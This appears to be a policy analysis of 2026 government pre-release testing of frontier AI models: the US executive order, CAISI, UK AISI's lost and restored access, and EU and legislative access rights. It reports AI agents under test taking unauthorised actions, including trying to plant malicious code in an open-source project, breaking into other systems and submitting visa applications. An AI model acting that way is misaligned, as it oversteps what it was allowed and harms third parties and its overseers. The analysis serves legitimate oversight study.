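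Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director determines the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but need not consult NIST on this decision. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not know exactly how they will judge its model.

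The framework offers developers three things they "would be able to" do:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

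Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models. According to an analysis at Just Security, the order could not lawfully have created such a scheme because it invokes no statute that would allow one. However, NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a compulsory scheme would need a government test of when a model becomes dangerous. If Congress later made review mandatory, officials would already have such a test to work from.

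The order provides no testing access after the 30-day window, which ends when the trusted partners receive the model, possibly weeks before the public does. Section 3 has no provision for testing the public version, later updates or changes to the safeguards. Section 2 directs officials to help agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure obtain covered models, where appropriate, to defend their own networks. But an agency that uses a model this way is a customer, and may have no permission to attack its safeguards or to use a helpful-only version. The order doesn't forbid later testing, so CAISI can still do it under its own agreements.

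The 30-day window is also a maximum with no minimum, so a developer could offer a week and still be within the terms. Under Section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not use it to stop officials who took 45 days.

### How voluntary the framework is

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the controls a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. In practice, the American public also lost access to the models until Anthropic had trained a new classifier.

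Two weeks later, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. At the government's request, the company gave the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who those partners were. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch about 12 days after the limited one.

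Critics with different politics reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes a similar case. A company that has just seen a rival lose its main product has reason to agree when officials ask it to delay.

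Neither case used the framework, because officials hadn't finished it. Export controls rest on separate law, and the Commerce Department could have applied them even if Trump had never signed the order. The events of June are therefore weak evidence of how the 30-day review works, but better evidence that section 3(c) gives developers little protection, since the government can delay a release by other means. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the lack of published rules, court review and a role for Congress.

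The Fable 5 case also shows a limit of testing before release. The weakness behind the dispute was discovered only after launch, and CAISI could not have tested the repair if its access had ended by then.

### Results and rules that stayed private

In the same month, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented the order. The Wall Street Journal reported this on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises its report. CAISI was to continue its evaluations internally and keep working with other agencies. Some in the administration thought the order assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

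Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. Budd supported the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work alongside CAISI. He asked that CAISI keep its role and that officials let it publish "to the extent possible", because published findings help other researchers and the companies that build tests. He also noted that CAISI's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

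The DeepSeek reports are a strong argument against a complete ban on publishing. Anyone can download those models, so CAISI needed no company's permission to test them and had no developer's secrets to protect. Unreleased American models are a harder case, because a report might reveal commercial secrets or point attackers to a weakness the developer has not yet fixed. A rule could treat reports on the two kinds of model differently.

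Officials also kept the new framework private. In early August the White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classified the cyber test and its threshold, but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, an official said that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone".

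Public information about the framework's contents comes mostly from people who attended or heard about briefings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, a covered model is one that has private weights, state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks". During the review, models would stay in high-security environments, where only certain employees could use them and detailed logs would record who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. They encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release, which makes the results more accurate at launch but leaves less time to fix any problems testers find.

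The framework leaves out open models, although their developers can't recall them after release. Starting with closed models is defensible because the leading ones are months ahead in hacking ability. But reviewing a company's closed model doesn't let officials find a dangerous ability in a particular open model before its developer publishes the weights. CAISI might be able to test the open model first if the developer has an agreement that covers it.

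The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. That day, Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asked in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) which models the framework covered, who had access to the document and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question already mattered in practice to Britain, because Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its testing of Mythos 5.1 in September.

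### The September accord and CAISSI's new superiors

On 29 September, after a summer in which models under test had broken into other organisations' systems, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the two-page document calls for four layers of control at each company:

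1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training as well as in use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Unlike the executive order, the accord has controls that apply throughout training and deployment. But it gives the government no access to any model. It creates no legal requirements, although the signatories accepted that lawmakers might eventually turn its measures into rules. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

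The accord's signatories also differ from the companies that have agreements with CAISI. Microsoft has an agreement but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five developers with agreements in May.

A new government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, now deals with the signatories. A State Department spokesman told Semafor that the task force took its first action in October, after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

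On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. By the end of the month, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to convene its board committee. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor before anyone had examined a model.

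The embedded evaluators already working at Anthropic and OpenAI might count as external auditors under the accord, which allows either an auditor or an evaluator. Other signatories may have to set up such arrangements from scratch. Auditing methods are also immature, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that frontier systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

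As the companies took on more of the checking, the government's own testers moved closer to the White House. Around April, the Commerce Secretary invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the institute jointly with his department, according to an October report by The Information that Reuters summarised. The three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to the same two men. In a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, two former government officials said CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The head of NIST was also CAISSI's acting director at the time.

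Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute CAISSI's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that a closer connection to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs. Neither the AP story nor The Information's report describes anyone changing a finding. But Cairncross, one of the institute's new superiors, had helped stop CAISI's publications in June, which limited what the public could learn from it. An outsider could detect interference by comparing CAISSI's published results with those of another tester, such as UK AISI, but not while CAISSI publishes nothing.

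### One updated model under both instruments

Suppose a company submits a covered model for review on 1 September. Trusted partners receive it on 1 October and the public on 20 October. In December the company trains the model further on programming, which also makes it better at hacking, and replaces the old version without changing the name.

| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
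| Does it apply in December? | Yes, because it covers assessment after deployment | Only if the company submits the update as a model that needs review |
| Who tests? | CAISSI, with specialists from other agencies | The NSA and other officials, under the unpublished framework |
| What do they look for? | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical risks | Advanced cyber abilities, and perhaps other national security risks |
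| Who learns the result? | The company and officials; the public only if CAISSI may publish | Officials, and the company "as appropriate" |

CAISI has permission to test the December version, but it needs notice of the update, a helpful-only version of it and available testers. If it finds a large improvement in hacking ability, it can warn the company and other agencies. The company can then strengthen its filters or withdraw the update, but the agreement is voluntary and CAISI cannot require either.

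Under the order, the government's review ended on 1 October. The text does not define when an update becomes a new model, though the framework might. If the company asks, officials decide whether the December version is covered and can examine it for up to 30 days before its release. If the company regards the update as routine, it can release the new version without telling anyone.

The gap is wider for a model that starts just below the threshold. Officials would have had no reason to use the 30-day window when the model was new, and an update after release could then push it past the threshold. They would have to learn of the change from CAISSI, the company or an attack. The order's test would not detect a change to the safeguards, because it measures only what a model can do. Loosening a filter would make the model's abilities easier to misuse without changing its score.

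Giving every update its own 30-day window would be impractical. At the release rate assumed earlier, a company releases three generations a year with four versions in each. If it submits only the first version of each generation, officials have access for 90 days a year and see three of the 12 versions. If it submits all 12 for 30 days each, the reviews take 360 days. Officials would then have nearly continuous access, but every repair and minor improvement could be delayed by a month. Reassessment focused on the differences between versions would suit this schedule much better. CAISI's agreements leave room for that, but the published text of the order does not mention it.

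### The case for secrecy and a fixed window

The best reason for keeping the tests secret is that a developer that knew the questions could train its models on them. A fixed window improves security by giving thieves less time to use a stolen login. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

A short window also delays developers less. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days. For a company that releases a new generation of models every four months, 90 days is about three-quarters of the time between launches, and 30 days is about a quarter. A long review would also delay defenders, who need the new model to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do.

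The argument that the review gives companies certainty is weaker. A company can plan around a review that ends on a known date, but the order doesn't specify what happens if officials dislike the results. OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 but learned it would have to wait. Axios' *AI+ Government* argued in June that the administration's case-by-case interventions, without clear rules, were creating major uncertainty for the industry. The framework may have reduced that uncertainty for the companies that have seen it, but it can't for a smaller developer that doesn't know whether its next model is covered.

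Secrecy also removes the outside check on the testers. The Federation of American Scientists objects that when the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, nobody else with the relevant expertise can catch a mistake. Officials might clear a dangerous model because their test was too easy, or hold back a harmless one. The Center for American Progress raises the possibility that a president could deliberately abuse the process by favouring a friendly company or giving one political party early access. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could not tell if it did, because the criteria are secret.

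The government has good reason to classify the test questions and any weakness that a developer has not yet fixed. It has much less reason to hide the definition of a covered model, the criteria for trusted partners, or the fact that a review took place. It can also publish general results. UK AISI's report on the Zero Energy range, for example, gave success rates without the details needed to repeat the attacks.

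The government could also keep checking a model after the 30-day window ends. A developer that had completed the review could agree to tell CAISSI about later changes and supply a helpful-only version after each retraining. The NSA would keep its classified test, and customers would not have to wait a month for every update. CAISSI would do most of the extra work and would probably need more staff.

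## Britain's lost and restored access, and what a legal right would change

UK AISI has no legal right to test a company's model, so it needs the developer's consent. In September 2026 Anthropic released its strongest model without first letting the institute test it. Later that month the press reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American officials had checked them. In October the British government announced that testing before release would continue.

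### Six weeks in autumn 2026

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first | Anthropic announced the release; the Financial Times reported the omission, and UK AISI's director later acknowledged it |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra after UK AISI has tested it | On-the-record statement from the Cabinet Office |
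| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Public launches |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request | Unnamed sources, with confirmation from a British official to Bloomberg the next day |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its request | Press report |
| 12 October | The British government says UK AISI will keep testing models before release | On-the-record statement from a minister |

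Anthropic did not explain at the time why it had left UK AISI out. Its announcement described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of US organisations" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The company was working with the American government to admit others at home and abroad. But that restriction can't fully explain the decision, because Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and UK AISI still tested it (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

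A White House request may have been the reason. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to be complying with the request, and gave Mythos 5.1 as the example. The dates leave some doubt, because later coverage places the request in September, and a test before a 1 September launch would have taken place in August. Either officials had told Anthropic earlier what they wanted, or the company made the first decision itself.

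A recent incident may also have made Anthropic more cautious. In August UK AISI reported that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs, and that 17 of the actions involved Mythos 5. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a human rejected it. Investigators found no harm outside the test. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. No public evidence connects that pause to the decision on Mythos 5.1.

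The same incident shows that the institute lost the chance to check Anthropic's results independently. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. UK AISI had enough experience with the older model to check that improvement, but no access to the new one. A customer account for Claude Fable 5.1, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, would have been a poor substitute.

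Outsiders did test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic reports that METR's results agreed with its own view that the risk from automated AI research was low. Kelly, citing the Financial Times, reports that American organisations similar to UK AISI had access. British officials told the newspaper they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Publicly, the Cabinet Office said only that the institute still worked closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

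### The White House request

Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, headed by Sean Cairncross. The stated aim, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The concern is reasonable for a model that can find software flaws, because each additional organisation with early access gives someone another opportunity to steal or misuse it.

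A senior administration official defended the request to Politico, saying that the developers were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". But UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release three weeks earlier. The official's statement could still be true if American testers had examined Astra first, but nobody has published the order of the tests.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that neither company would discuss the request when journalists asked (Politico approached Anthropic, and Bloomberg approached OpenAI), and that both outlets got no answer from the White House. The public therefore has no official text of the request, and can't tell how long the companies were to wait or what would have counted as a finished review.

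It is also unclear whether the request affected the three models released on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treats Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. The reports show that officials made a request, but not whether British testers had already seen the three models.

On paper, the White House asked for a delay rather than a ban, but a delay can use up all the time before a launch. Under Executive Order 14409, American officials may have a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. If they used all 30 days and the company released the model the next day, UK AISI could start testing only after launch.

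The companies could legally have refused a request, but doing so would have been a commercial risk. They had seen the Commerce Department use export controls against Anthropic's models in June.

### The reversal

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters summary of the Telegraph's story on the reversal. President Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The firmest evidence comes from Britain, where Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said on 12 October the United Kingdom had worked closely with the United States to keep its access. The Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for the change, and he credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together.

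When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. But he added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

In their 2025 accounts, OpenAI and Anthropic accurately described their work with the institutes as ongoing, but UK AISI could continue only if the companies consented and the American government allowed it. The need for American permission attracted little attention until the White House used it to block access. UK AISI lost access despite its skill and its funding, which Bloomberg describes as the largest of any government body that regularly tests frontier models.

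### Tests since October

UK AISI's December results on GPT-6.2 Astra came from four days of testing before the model's release, according to Constantin. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that the version it tested had its cyber safeguards disabled, so OpenAI gave the institute more access than a customer would get. But four days of testing looks more like a one-off test than the months of joint work in 2025.

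The position with Anthropic is less clear. The institute had tested Anthropic's models earlier in the year, beginning with the first of the Mythos series, whose hacking abilities it assessed in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four weeks after the reversal. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos through recently expanded verification programmes, which are for customers, not government testers. It is not publicly known whether UK AISI tested either model before release, or ever received Mythos 5.1.

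The test of GPT-6.2 Astra is good evidence that OpenAI still cooperates, but it does little to show that the reversal restored any access, because UK AISI had already tested OpenAI's previous flagship in early September, before the request became public. A published British test of a new Anthropic model would be much better evidence of restored access.

### The European Union's power to demand access

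The European Union has the kind of legal right that Britain lacks. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose model on either of two grounds:

- to check whether the company is complying with the Act, if the information it has supplied is insufficient
- to investigate systemic risks, meaning dangers large enough to affect the whole EU market, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

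Before the Commission requests access, the AI Office must consult a board of representatives from the member states. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards, which gives both sides a chance to settle the matter informally. The Commission can then request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, a deadline, and the fines for refusing. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

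The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. A company that intentionally or negligently fails to provide access now risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40bn could be fined up to €1.2bn. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal.

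The Commission's power to request access under the EU AI Act does not depend on a launch date, so it can make a new request after an update. But it has to justify each request, and the Act does not oblige companies to keep an account open for testers between requests. The AI Office also has to find out that a model has changed, and companies may not report a small change under the EU code for months.

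The power is weaker before release because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. This could deny the AI Office access to a model during the weeks when UK AISI has usually tested, and to models that a company uses only in-house. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems, the Commission asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

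Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month. So far the Commission seems to have asked for information, not access to a model. Nobody yet knows how quickly a company would comply with a demand for access, or how useful that access would be.

### Bills in Washington and London

Legislators in both countries have proposed duties for AI developers, but only some of the proposals would help government testers get access to models. None had become law by early December 2026.

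| Proposal | What it would require | Effect on updated models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, US Senate, 2025 | Developers join a federal testing programme before deploying an advanced system, and hand over material such as code, training data and weights on request | Officials could make a new request after an update |
| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | Evaluators need no licence, and the government can block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Officials would need evidence about the new version |
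| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, US Congress, 2026 | A ban on superintelligent AI and on systems with listed "precursor" traits, and a pause in advanced development | An update that gave a model a listed trait would make it illegal |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, UK Parliament, 2026 | A ban on developing superintelligent AI in Britain, with government monitoring and restriction of possible precursors | Monitoring would have to follow updates to notice a new precursor |

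The first of these comes closest to a right of access. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would place the testing programme in the Department of Energy and penalise developers at least $1m a day for deploying a system without complying. Developers would have to supply material on request, which could give officials far more than an API does, including the model weights. Officials would then have to protect the weights, which are among the industry's most valuable files, from theft.

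Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October, after the company had circulated it confidentially in Congress. Requiring officials to convince a court makes it harder for them to favour one company or delay a launch without giving reasons, as critics say they did in June. But officials would struggle to show that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk without testing it first, especially if it is an update they have not seen. The court's power to block a model would therefore be of little use without a separate right to test each version. Safety advocates criticised the draft as too weak. Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part, which would override some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

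Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Inspectors would need some access to enforce such a ban, but the purpose of that access would be to stop certain models rather than to test and repair them.

The British bill has a similar purpose. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and Jones reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present it to Parliament on 8 September, just as the news about Mythos 5.1 came out. Private members' bills like this one seldom become law without the government's support. The government made a more direct proposal in November 2024, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. The agreements were still voluntary when Britain lost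 access to Mythos 5.1. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that, after the reversal, the government was preparing to call for international regulation.

### Would a British law have kept the access open?

Kyle's binding agreements might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1 in September. A law could most easily apply to models that companies offer in Britain, and Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there, though it did offer Fable 5.1 for general use. If the law covered every configuration of the underlying model, Fable's release would also have given UK AISI a right to the version with fewer safeguards. A law covering only the product on sale would have given the institute Fable 5.1 with its filters on.

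Anthropic would then have had to choose between a British law and an American request. It could have refused the request, and its legal duty in Britain would have given it a respectable reason to do so. But the White House could have responded with export controls. Anthropic would then have been unable to obey both governments, and would probably have withdrawn the model from Britain. British businesses would have lost the product, and UK AISI would still have been unable to test it.

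A national law therefore protects testers better against a developer's change of mind than against the developer's home government. CAISI doesn't have this problem, because the leading closed models come from American companies and Congress can legislate for them directly. The European Union is in between, because it has no authority over American export policy but its market is large enough that a developer would lose a great deal by leaving.

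Britain could reduce the risk from Washington by signing an agreement with the US government. The agreement might let American officials test first but guarantee UK AISI a minimum period before release, say ten working days, and require written notice before either side suspended the arrangement. A future president could still break it, but openly breaking a published agreement would be more politically damaging than making a private request to two companies.

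### What consent provides and what a law can compel

The best argument for voluntary access is that the companies helped the institutes in 2025. OpenAI, for example, provided special test configurations, and Anthropic was in daily contact with the testers. Both companies wanted the findings because the findings improved their products.

Legislators would struggle to write that kind of help into a statute. They can require a working API, a helpful-only model and a reply within a set number of days, but they can't make an engineer mention that a filter has been giving odd results. A company that fears a fine may also send every answer through its lawyers and supply only what the request lists.

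Voluntary access works best with companies that already want to be tested. A developer with poor safeguards has more to hide and can decline. Voluntary access is also least reliable during a dispute, when an independent check would be most useful. It gives testers a reason to be tactful too, as METR acknowledged after its Hugging Face investigation. UK AISI published its findings about Mythos 5's unauthorised actions weeks before Anthropic left the institute out of the next release. There is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating, and the White House request is at least as plausible a cause.

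A legal right can also be slow. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2 after 69 days. If the Commission needed a month to consult the member states and justify a request, and the company took six weeks to comply or challenge it, the testers would receive a model that Anthropic had already replaced. Their findings might still apply to the new version, but they would have to test it to find out. A law could avoid much of this delay by requiring automatic access to every new version, as a rolling API arrangement would, so that officials didn't have to justify each request.

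A government would also need to hire testers, or it could seldom use a legal right of access. At the 60 person-weeks assumed earlier for a full assessment, testing one model from each of five developers would take 300 person-weeks, or about seven people for a year. If companies did not help the testers and the work took twice as long, it would take about 14 people. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff but no legal right to access models.

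The two approaches are compatible. Companies and testers could keep working informally from week to week, with a legal minimum that applied only if a company withdrew. The EU's structured dialogue allows for something like this, since a company that knows the Commission can demand access has more reason to cooperate beforehand. The minimum would need to include notice of each update, access to the version with the fewest safeguards and enough time to test it. There is no evidence yet on whether companies would be less open with testers who could demand access, but the Commission's first demand for access to a model should provide some.
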